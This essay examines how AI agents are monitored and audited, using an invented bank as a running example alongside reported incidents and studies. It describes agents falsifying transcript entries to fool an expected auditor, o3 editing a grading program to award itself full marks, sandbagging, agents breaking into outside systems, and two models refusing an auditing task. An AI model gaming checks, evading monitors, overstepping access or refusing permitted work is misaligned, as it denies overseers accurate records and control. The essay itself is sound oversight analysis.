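A clerk who finds the errors her bank has planted has shown that she can spot a fault when the file in front of her is accurate. In her ordinary work, though, an agent has written most of the file, and an AI auditor may have chosen which files she sees. A tamper-evident log can show that nobody changed an entry afterwards, but not that the entry was true when it was written or that the auditor understood it.

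### The agent's explanation of its own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually hands over the new code with a written account of what it did and why, which the reviewer reads before or alongside the code. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that this makes the review less independent, because the reviewer ends up confirming that the code fits the agent's stated intent instead of working out what the code does. They call this "rationale-anchored review". They don't think more time would solve it, since a careful reviewer has read the same explanation as a hurried one.

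Suppose the bank's agent attaches a note to the married applicant's file saying that her passport and payslip belong to different people. A clerk who reads the note first will look for a difference between the documents and find one.

Carlucci and colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford University and the AI risk organisation SaferAI, reached this idea through functional resonance analysis, one of three safety methods they took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The method looks for ways a system can fail even when every part works as designed. They divided a typical AI company's use of coding agents into six functions, including writing code, adding it to the company's software and monitoring the agents. They listed what each function passes to the others, then asked what would happen if the performance of several was barely acceptable at the same time.

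Carlucci and colleagues' result is a hypothesis based on what AI companies have published about their practices, although the method is meant for observing how people really work. A language model helped suggest candidate patterns, and the researchers say they haven't confirmed that any of them occurs in practice. Still, rationale-anchored review fits what Dhanorkar and colleagues heard from developers, some of whom took a sensible plan as a sign that the finished code was sound.

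Another of their patterns concerns the standard reviewers use to judge new work. A coding agent reads the company's existing code before it writes more, and reviewers rely on the same code to decide what looks normal. As agents write more of the code and its tests, any consistent bias they have becomes part of the tests that should catch it. The bank would have this problem if it gave its AI auditor last year's decisions as examples of good practice and agents had made most of them. Rejecting people with two surnames would then look normal. The bank could avoid this by keeping a set of cases that clerks decided without seeing an agent's work.

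### What a chain of thought is worth as evidence

A reviewer who distrusts the finished explanation an agent writes for others can read its chain of thought, which the agent writes while working out its answer. On a hard task, the agent may need this reasoning to reach the answer at all, in which case the text probably contains some of the real reasons.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI, argues that when a model reasons in human language, overseers can and should check that reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. The paper also says that this method, like every other known method of oversight, misses some misbehaviour, and that it may be fragile. The signatories recommend using it alongside other safeguards and want developers to consider how their decisions about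 a model might affect how well its reasoning can be monitored.

Experiments suggest that a model's chain of thought is a useful but incomplete record of its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only an agent's actions. Leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable, and longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. Developers can therefore replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model is about as capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall.

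*Monitoring Monitorability* also reports encouraging results for weak monitors. A weak model monitoring a stronger agent did better when it had more computing power to think with, and it gained more from this when it could read the agent's chain of thought. It also did better when the agent was asked follow-up questions and the monitor could see the reasoning behind the replies. The bank's auditor could ask A-0417 why it treated two surnames as a failed identity check. The reply would still come from the model under suspicion, but it might point to a badly worded instruction that a person could then check.

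The manager can learn more from what a chain of thought includes than from what it leaves out. If it includes the sentence "the surnames differ, so I should reject", she knows where to start. But if it contains only "the application fails the checks", she learns almost nothing and can't conclude that the surnames played no part.

A model might also change its reasoning text to satisfy a monitor. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities that tested whether models can do this when told to. The researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. The models followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. These low rates are reassuring about the models tested, but even the newest of them, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, already have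 successors. A model that can't edit its reasoning on request may also leave things out of it.

The more recent evidence is less encouraging. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review to set out how oversight might get harder as AI develops. UK AISI then tested leading models before their release and tracked the properties that make them monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

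UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. It describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. An incident in the institute's own testing gives it a practical reason for caution. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts that incident among those in which AI systems did not behave as intended.

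A bank can therefore act on a chain of thought that reveals a fault, but it shouldn't treat a clean one as proof that there was no fault. Some systems may also evade monitors, which would make a clean chain of thought even weaker evidence. Any reliability the bank measures applies only to the model it tested, and the trend UK AISI describes suggests the next model's chain of thought could be less reliable.

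### Messages that people can't follow

Agents that work together also write to one another, and nobody designs those messages for an outside reader. The failures Reid and colleagues examine include legibility collapse, in which communication between agents "drifts beyond human legibility."

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's systems. The incident provides the most detailed example so far of how hard such messages can be to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board within days.

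The agents wrote their messages in an unusual form of English. One of the first was a single string of capitals that ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that posted it was asking for help. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the output of the faulty code it was supposed to use went nowhere, or had no "consumer". Other agents often responded as though such messages were clear. METR suggests that the agents shared a lot of context, since they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

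METR's investigators had less context. They thought "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was the name of an agent.

The messages were cryptic from the beginning, so they aren't evidence of drift. The board had no proper place for text, so agents put messages in file paths, which probably explains some of the style. People worked out what many of the messages meant once they had enough context. But the example shows that agents can unintentionally write messages that outsiders can't follow. The bank could reduce this risk by having A-0417 and D-88 exchange fixed fields, such as a surname and a document type, instead of free text.

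### False entries in a transcript

Some of the tool calls recorded in the Hugging Face incident were false, though engineers usually consider tool calls more reliable than the chain of thought. METR estimates that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it studied (roughly 90), so that the recorded command wasn't the one that ran. All the cases it found were small tests and obvious to a reader. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but it acknowledges that sufficiently good tampering might be undetectable.

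A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, but an independent log of what ran might have, provided the agents couldn't reach it.

The agents falsified their records because they expected an AI auditor to read them, which is worrying for anyone who plans to use AI auditors. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking benchmark, ExploitGym, in which some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. OpenAI had not set up a model to check their transcripts, but the agents' reasoning assumed that one would read them and disqualify the agents, so they began looking for ways to change what it would read.

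METR could establish this because the agents discussed it freely in their chains of thought, which in this case were better evidence than some of the tool calls. One incident is weak evidence of how agents behave in general. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and they were taking a hacking test. An agent that processes loan applications has much less reason and opportunity to falsify a log.

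### How often AI auditors are right

Even an accurate record is useful only if the auditor reads it correctly. Testing an auditor requires transcripts in which people have already identified the misbehaviour. In October 2025, METR assembled such a collection, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), from AI agents' work on two of its benchmarks. Human reviewers labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour, and METR tested how well AI models could identify the same cases.

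The misbehaviour in the collection includes reward hacking, in which an agent games the test. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, had to build a system that solved a programming contest problem. It found that it shared some code with the program that marked its work, and edited that code to give every answer full marks. The collection also includes sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging cases by telling a model to do badly, then removing the instruction from its reasoning text.

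Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's test a year later. They retested GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Users can make an auditor stricter or more lenient, so Hall and Thompson compared the models at the same false-positive rate. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of sound transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

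Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the job. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have gotten the models to comply, but they left METR's wording unchanged so the results would be comparable. If a bank's auditor refused some files, the bank would have to count those files as unread.

These scores may overstate how well the auditors perform. The auditors were scored against human labels, so if the human reviewers and an auditor both missed a clever piece of cheating, the test would count the transcript as sound. Some cases were also easy. In one, o3 wrote in its chain of thought that the official scorer would "believe every submission is correct", and every auditor flagged that transcript. Researchers had edited the reasoning text in the sandbagging cases, which removed an important clue and may partly explain why auditors caught fewer of them.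 If chains of thought become less informative, as UK AISI expects, auditors could lose the same kind of clue in ordinary work.

MALT also tests for cheating, while the bank's agents mostly make honest mistakes. An auditor that recognises an edited scoring program may not notice that an agent has mistaken a weekly wage for a monthly one.

### Forty faults among 538 alarms

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but don't look feasible when catching nearly every case is very important. The invented bank shows why they are unsuited to catching nearly every case.

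Suppose that 50 of the day's 10,000 applications contain a fault and that the bank's auditor performs as well as the best auditors did on sandbagging. It catches 40 of the 50 (80%) and misses ten. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,950 sound applications, or about 498. The clerks receive about 538 alarms, of which 40 are real. At ten minutes each, reading them takes about 90 hours, a full day's work for about 11 people.

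| Faulty applications a day | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 500 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 498 | 7.4% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 475 | 46% |

The auditor is equally accurate in all three rows, but the number of sound applications for each faulty one changes. When faults are rare, even a small error rate on sound applications produces far more false alarms than true ones. If a bank improved its agents until only five applications a day were faulty, more than 99% of the auditor's alarms would be false, and the bank would find it extremely hard to work with.

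The auditor still saves a lot of work. A clerk would have to read an average of 200 files to find one fault without it, but only about 13 with it. She also has to recognise the fault, though. If the clerks recognised only 44% of the real faults in the files they read, as the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos did, they would correct about 18 of the original 50.

For half of the auditor's alarms to be real while it still catches 40 faults, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4%. A stricter threshold for raising alarms would lower that rate, but the auditor would then miss more faults. Loosening the threshold might catch some of the ten faults it now misses, but would also produce more false alarms.

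Those ten are hard to find in any other way. They are among about 9,460 applications that the auditor passed, or roughly one in every 950, so clerks who read a random 300 have about a 27% chance of finding even one. The auditor caught most of the other cases, but a single one it missed can mean that an applicant's passport goes to a stranger.

#### Estimating how common a fault is

The other half of Hall and Thompson's conclusion rests on the fact that errors matter less when nobody needs to know which alarms are real. If the bank knows how often its auditor errs, it can correct for the errors in the total. Let p be the true share of faulty applications, r the recall, f the false-positive rate, and q the share of applications the auditor flags. Then

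q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

and rearranging gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

The bank's auditor flagged 538 applications, or 5.38%. With r at 80% and f at 5%, p is 0.38 / 75, or about 0.5%. That is 50 applications, which is the correct number. The bank learns how many applications had faults, but not which ones.

This works much better for common faults than for rare ones. If the bank has slightly misjudged the false-positive rate and it is really 4.5%, the same 538 flags would imply about 117 faulty applications. If it is really 5.5%, the formula gives a negative number. With a fault that affects 10% of applications, the same uncertainty hardly matters, because the estimate stays between 9.4% and 10.6%.

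Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough takes a lot of work. To know a rate of about 5% to within half a percentage point, the bank would have to run the auditor on about 7,300 applications that people had already confirmed as sound. For a rare fault, the bank would do better to have clerks check a random 100 of the 538 alarms. They would find seven or eight real faults, which suggests about 40 among all the alarms. Since the auditor misses 20% of faults, the total would be about 50. One day's sample would give only a rough estimate, but combining samples from several weeks would make it steadier.

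So AI auditors are good for estimating how often a behaviour occurs, as long as the behaviour is fairly common and people keep checking some of the results. A developer could use them to learn whether a new model games its tests more often than the old one did.

### METR's AI analysts

MALT tests whether auditors can recognise types of misbehaviour that people have already defined. After the Hugging Face incident, investigators had to make sense of events that nobody had categorised in advance. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August 2026, investigating what the agents had done, how they had worked together, and how they had reasoned about it.

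Their material included about 1,300 transcripts, each from one run of an agent. According to Hall and Thompson, the transcripts were often millions of tokens long. If they averaged just one million, a person reading at 240 words a minute would need about 68,000 hours to read them all, or 34 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, with each agent often directing a tree of sub-agents. The agents looked for patterns and picked out a few excerpts for people to inspect. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and took no payment for the investigation. The computing came to about $300 per transcript. That is a reasonable price for understanding a serious incident, but no bank could pay it for each of 10,000 daily applications. The bank's 40-step traces are much shorter, though, and would cost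 a small fraction of that amount to read.

The analysis gave an account that no single transcript could. It sorted the messages by purpose, estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and traced the instructions that agents gave one another. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, but even 15% would mean that one agent had directed a substantial part of the work.

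#### What METR warns about

METR describes its analysts as "often-unreliable", and gives three reasons to be cautious about what they found.

The analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The model that sorted messages was so bad at distinguishing two kinds of cheating that METR merged them.

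The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analyst's write-up did not plainly describe this as malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analyst, running on the same model, review the case. Instead of correcting the write-up, it suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. This looks like the AI equivalent of rationale-anchored review.

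Finally, METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had deliberately misled it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that was doing the analysis. METR noticed no lying but wasn't confident that it would have. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company, but they haven't answered that question in their published results.

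Checking by hand helped METR's investigators less than one might expect. They often couldn't interpret an excerpt without a lot of surrounding context. The analysts' reports ran to well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings, so the investigators had to take much of the analysis on trust. Steinhardt's case for AI auditors, by contrast, assumes that confirming a finding takes much less work than making it.

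AI systems had largely carried out this research, and UK AISI notes that developers increasingly use AI in this way to speed up their own work. Some of the errors were hard to see, as they would be in any finished research. A chart that omits half the data still looks complete. When a model both chooses and summarises the examples, a reader who checks them will find them accurate and may still get the wrong general picture. If all the analysts run on one model, their agreement adds little evidence, since they may share the same mistake.

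METR thinks a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of its analysts' errors, but it also says nobody could have done a comparable investigation by hand in the time available. The alternative to a flawed account in August was therefore a better one that might have taken people decades to produce. Counts of messages and the broad order of events are probably more dependable than individual anecdotes, because an analyst's sympathies affect a count less.

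The transcripts also don't show what caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants a full inquiry to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months.

### Auditors that are late or out of date

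Even an accurate audit is no help if it arrives too late. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they monitor coding agents after a session ends. A risky change may already be in the company's software by the time a reviewer receives the warning. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI's monitoring covers nearly all internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes.

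Half an hour is quick compared with most audits, but the married applicant's run took only 51 seconds, from opening her form to sending the letter. If the bank handles 1,000 applications an hour, its agents would get through about 500 more before the auditor reported the first fault. Somebody would then have to decide to stop them, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that a company's own approval procedures can delay a stop command until it no longer does any good. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

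Auditors also go out of date. When a developer releases a new model, the agents' behaviour can change suddenly, while the auditor's rules and thresholds still suit the old model. A recall of 80% measured in the spring may no longer hold after a summer upgrade.

Other changes happen gradually, as staff grant occasional exceptions or delete alarms that have never caught anything. At the bank, a rule that flags emails with passports attached might go two years without a real case. An engineer who wanted fewer alerts could reasonably remove it, and a real case could come a month later. Carlucci and colleagues worry that many such decisions respond to the same pressures, such as productivity and fatigue from false alarms, so that several safeguards weaken together. Like their other patterns, this one is inferred from how the system fits together, and only companies' own data could show how often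 it happens.

The remedy is to keep testing the auditor. OpenAI does a version of this, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. For some of its traffic, a cheap first check looks for suspicious activity, and the company sends a random 5% of what passes to a more thorough reviewer. If the bank had clerks read 5% of the 9,460 applications that its auditor passes each day, about ten people would be needed to read the 473 files. On average, they would find one missed fault every two days, out of the ten missed each day.

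OpenAI claims that when it replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Detecting a known incident in a replay is an easier test than detecting a new one.

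monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, want outsiders to run the harder test. They observe that developers often build monitors from their own models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. They would have independent evaluators work inside a company and check specific claims about its monitors. One claim is that the monitors cover every internal use of agents, another is that they would detect agents running without authorisation, and a third is that the monitors themselves deserve trust.

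A bank can do a small version of this with the planted cases it already uses to test its clerks. An AI auditor could work through the cases in a day, so the bank could repeat the test whenever it installs a new model. It would need to write some new cases each time, because if an engineer kept adjusting the auditor until it passed the old ones, the test would soon measure how well the auditor knew those cases instead of how well it could audit.

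## Who may see the records, who pays and who must act

Before dawn on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach from an email in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs who knew what and when from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

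| Date | Who knew | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody, though OpenAI had a record of the run | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, where nobody notices the message that day | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials | 92 |
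| 24 September | The public | 97 |

OpenAI found the run by searching its records of billions of runs, so both the records and the search worked. But only Services Australia could fix the flaw in its portal, and it knew nothing for 83 days. OpenAI then emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone read the message.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. If it had taken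 patient records, the patients would not have known for three months.

By 1 October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 other organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI says it prefers to notify when an agent's activity exposes a possible weakness, even if the information may have been public anyway, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. A notice therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent successfully broke in.

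OpenAI expects its review of about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data to take months. The review costs more than $500,000 a day, according to *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026). A hundred days at that rate would cost $50 million, or about a dollar per gigabyte. According to *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Guardian report, agents entered a New South Wales government website in June. OpenAI discovered this only on 29 September and told the state after a 48-hour review.

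People with the power to act can also receive information and decide not to act on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents that would break into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

How a company classifies a problem can affect who hears about it. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI treated its models' unwanted editing of a wiki as a research matter, the kind it normally describes in research publications. It treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and, by its own account, disclosed it the next day. The company has also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Outsiders have no list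 of the cases it considered but did not disclose.

### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest official account of these difficulties comes from NIST, the US standards institute. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) asked people who build, use and study AI systems what stops them from monitoring those systems after release. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. These counts add up to 216, but Rao and colleagues report a total of over 250.

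They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments and extracts from the papers by subject, revising their categories as participants commented on them. This produced a good list of obstacles that practitioners recognise, but it can't show how common each one is. The literature review also stopped in June 2025, a year before the agents' break-ins.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. Applied to the invented bank, the categories show how widely the evidence is scattered.

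| Category | A question for the bank | Who would hold the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Do the agents still read payslips correctly after a model upgrade? | The bank and the document company |
| Operational | Did the address register fail to answer this morning? | The bank and the register |
| Human factors | Can a clerk tell why a case has reached her? | The bank, if it asks its clerks |
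| Security | Can hidden text in a payslip make an agent accept the applicant? | The bank and the model's developer |
| Compliance | Did an agent reject anyone on identity grounds? | The bank |
| Large-scale impacts | Do recently married people find it harder to borrow? | No single organisation, since it takes several banks' figures |

The developer of a model often doesn't know what it is used for unless the deployer monitors its use and reports back. Deployers can also lack information about their suppliers. One workshop participant complained of being unable to see what outside applications would do with the organisation's data. At the bank, the developer could see that a model call failed but not that an applicant lost a loan. The bank would see the lost loan, but it wouldn't know whether agents used by the developer's other customers had made the same mistake.

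Some of the gaps have legal causes. Rao and colleagues cite research by Pratt and Tanjaya, who point out that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. A developer may also have promised business customers to keep their data private.

Other gaps come from incentives. Participants said companies had little reason to report incidents and that much of the relevant information was proprietary. Some suppliers won't build monitoring features unless customers pay for them. Qualified staff are hard to hire, and one participant described waiting months for permission to run a field study.

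Even people who want to report a problem may not know where to send it. Workshop participants were unsure whether a model's misbehaviour counted as an ordinary security vulnerability, and the public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria. Several questions the workshops left open are about responsibility more than technology. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

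### Full traces or a company's own summary

A regulator who distrusts the bank could ask for all its traces. The married applicant's trace contains her passport, payslip, address and change of surname. If a clerk reviewed the case, the trace would also show how long the review took and whether the clerk disagreed with the agent. It would also reveal the bank's income threshold and the text of its instructions. A competitor could copy these, and a fraudster could use them to forge a payslip that just passes.

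People may be identifiable from records even after their names are deleted. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from Chan and colleagues that the times and details in an incident report could identify an agent's user even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing about them. Someone who knew that a friend had applied for a loan at 10:40 on a certain morning could probably tell which record was hers.

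The bank could publish a summary instead, but outsiders would have to trust its choice of what to summarise. Suppose it sends 20,000 rejections in a month and 1,000 of them are wrong, nearly all because of mismatched surnames. Its staff recheck 500 of the rejections made for low income, find five mistakes, and announce that 99% of the rejections they checked were correct. The announcement is true, but the figure for all rejections is 95%. Outsiders can't discover the difference without knowing how the bank picked the 500.

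A summary can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are easy to get. For example, rejections for low income are easy to recheck because the payslip and threshold are both on file, but checking a surname may require writing to the applicant.

### Access without publication

One compromise is to let a vetted auditor read the traces on the bank's own computers. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and publishes conclusions but no files. METR's reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack worked roughly like this, with investigators visiting OpenAI's offices.

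The auditor herself has to choose which files to read, or she is only checking the bank's summary. She could learn about the rejections nobody read by drawing a random sample from the complete list. She also needs to be able to return when the bank changes its model, but one NIST participant observed that outside evaluations are often one-off events.

#### Answering set questions

A regulator may not need to see any files. It could send the bank a question, such as how many of last month's rejections cited a surname mismatch, and have software at the bank compute the answer from the log and send back only the number.

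Someone who sees only numbers can still learn private details about individuals. Suppose the regulator, or someone who has obtained its answers, learns that 500 rejections cited a mismatch and that 499 of those applicants live outside a certain street. If only one person on that street applied, the two numbers together show why the bank rejected her.

Computer scientists protect against this by adding a small random number to each answer. The standard they use, differential privacy, requires that for every possible answer

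Pr(answer with her record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(answer without her record)

and that the same holds with the two sides exchanged. Here Pr means probability and ε sets the strength of the protection. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so including her record can make any answer at most about 11% more likely. For a simple count, software can meet this standard by drawing the random number from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the reported count falls within about 30 of the true one 95% of the time.

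That is accurate enough for a count of 500, but the noise hides a difference of one. It would therefore hide a single case in which an applicant's passport went to a stranger, as would a summary like Clio's.

Every further question also weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. After ten questions at 0.1 each, the total is 1 and the factor rises from 1.11 to about 2.72, so the regulator must choose its questions carefully. It also needs assurance that the bank ran them on the whole log, and making the log tamper-evident isn't enough to provide that.

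#### Deleting records on time

A retention limit reduces the risk to privacy, since nobody can leak or misuse deleted records. But the limit has to be long enough for someone to notice the harm. OpenAI needed up to 54 days to find the Medicare break-in, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days might never have found it. The New South Wales access happened in June and came to light on 29 September, at least 91 days later, so under a 90-day limit OpenAI would have deleted the evidence before looking for it.

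The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping high-risk systems' logs would have been long enough in both cases. To allow for harms that take longer to appear, the bank could delete passport scans and payslips after, say, a year but keep a short entry with the decision, the reason and the version of the instructions. An investigator could still count the rejections that cited a surname mismatch, but could no longer tell whether a particular applicant's two names belonged to one person.

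### Monitoring according to risk

All these arrangements cost less if companies keep detailed records only where they are most likely to need them, as Srikumar and Nguyen argued in July 2026. They think engineering budgets currently determine what companies monitor, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. They propose that each company monitor agents more heavily where a failure would be more serious.

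A company can start doing this without waiting for its industry to agree on a shared format. Srikumar and Nguyen acknowledge that the records of one client's application may still be spread across several companies that don't share them. They want any shared format to specify from the start who may read the logs and how long companies keep them.

The approach depends on someone judging the risk correctly before anything goes wrong. The agent in the Medicare case was looking up public spending, and Albanese described the portal it entered as "non-sensitive". A company that ranked its agents by their purpose could easily have put this one in the lowest tier, with agents that summarise meetings.

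A mistake of this kind tends to go unnoticed, because the company collects less of the evidence that would correct it. Suppose the bank's AI auditor reads every loan application and catches 80% of serious faults, while staff read a random 1% of the runs in which other agents summarise meetings. If a serious fault occurs once a day among the loans, the auditor would find it in a little over a day, on average. Staff would take about 100 days to find an equally frequent fault among the meeting summaries, even if they recognised it in every run they read. If the summarising agent can also send email, it could send 100 confidential documents to the wrong people in that time.

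The bank can make the mistake less likely if it ranks agents by what they can do as well as by their purpose. An agent that can browse the internet, run code or send messages would go into a higher tier whatever its task. The bank would review the tier whenever an agent gained a new tool, and staff would keep reading some low-tier runs at random. Participants in the NIST workshops hadn't settled whether monitoring should depend on risk or on the particular use, but companies could at least check which tools an agent has without predicting every use.

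### Who pays

Companies that run agents currently pay for most monitoring. OpenAI estimates that, for its most capable models, monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, though this varies a lot by type of work. Anthropic's staged screening of conversations added only about 1%, but the two systems are designed to detect different things.

The bank might spend less on computing for the monitor than on clerks to read its alarms. Suppose the bank's agents cost ten cents per application, or $1,000 a day. Monitoring at 20% of that cost would add $200. If the monitor raised 538 alarms a day, as in the earlier example of an AI auditor, clerks would need about 90 hours to read them, which would cost about $3,600 at $40 an hour. If a regulator required only the automatic check, the bank could save most of the money by not reading the alarms.

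Other people bear costs that never appear in the developer's accounts. Services Australia's security staff worked for days, sometimes overnight, to confirm what OpenAI already knew. The agency had no say in whether OpenAI's agents visited its portal or how closely OpenAI watched them.

If the company that runs the agents pays for audit visits, it has a reason to prevent them. But if it also chooses the auditor and pays her directly, she has a reason to avoid findings that would lose her the next contract. A government could remove that problem by charging the company a fee and assigning the auditor itself. A fixed fee would still be harder for small deployers to afford than for a large bank, so the fee might have to rise with the number of actions a company's agents take.

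### The duties that exist

Governments have begun to require some disclosure, but few of their arrangements give an outsider both the evidence and the power to act on it.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who can compel a change |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's register of government algorithms | Anyone can read a description of the tools that public bodies have entered | Nobody through the register itself |
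| Incident reports under the EU's AI Act | A national authority sees the provider's report of a serious incident | The authority, which can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system |
| Incident reports under California's 2025 law on frontier AI | The state's emergency services office sees the report, and the public gets anonymised summaries | The attorney general can seek fines from a developer that fails to report |
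| Illinois's independent audits, from 2028 | An auditor from outside the company examines it | The state, as far as its law allows, because an auditor can only report |
| California's registry of AI auditors | The public can find out who the registered auditors are | A registry gives a hold over auditors, not over the companies they examine |
| The White House accord of September 2026 | An external auditor and a committee of the company's board | The company itself |

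#### Public registers

Since 2024, Britain has required central government departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. The register has grown since then, but readers can't tell from its length how complete it is, because nothing in it shows which tools departments left out. To check, someone would have to compare the register with an independent list, such as departments' software contracts.

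A register also describes tools, not individual decisions. If the invented bank were a public body, the married applicant could learn from its entry that software handles applications, and perhaps that staff review doubtful ones. She couldn't learn that no one had reviewed hers. The entry would still give a journalist or a member of parliament something to ask about, which most people don't have when a private company uses an agent.

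#### Incident reporting

The EU and California both generally give a company 15 days to report, with shorter deadlines for the most serious cases. Under the AI Act, the period starts no later than when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident. If such a rule had covered the Medicare break-in and the period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it sent its email. The rule would not have covered the 54 days before 12 August, when OpenAI may not have known about the break-in. A company that never searches its logs can meet such a deadline indefinitely, so a reporting duty needs to come with a duty to search them.

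Neither law would clearly have applied. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. California's definition covers deaths and injuries in some circumstances, and events connected with catastrophic risk. An agent copying file names from a statistics portal probably meets neither definition. The married applicant's rejection probably wouldn't meet California's either, but under the AI Act her lawyer could argue that the bank's system had breached her right to equal treatment.

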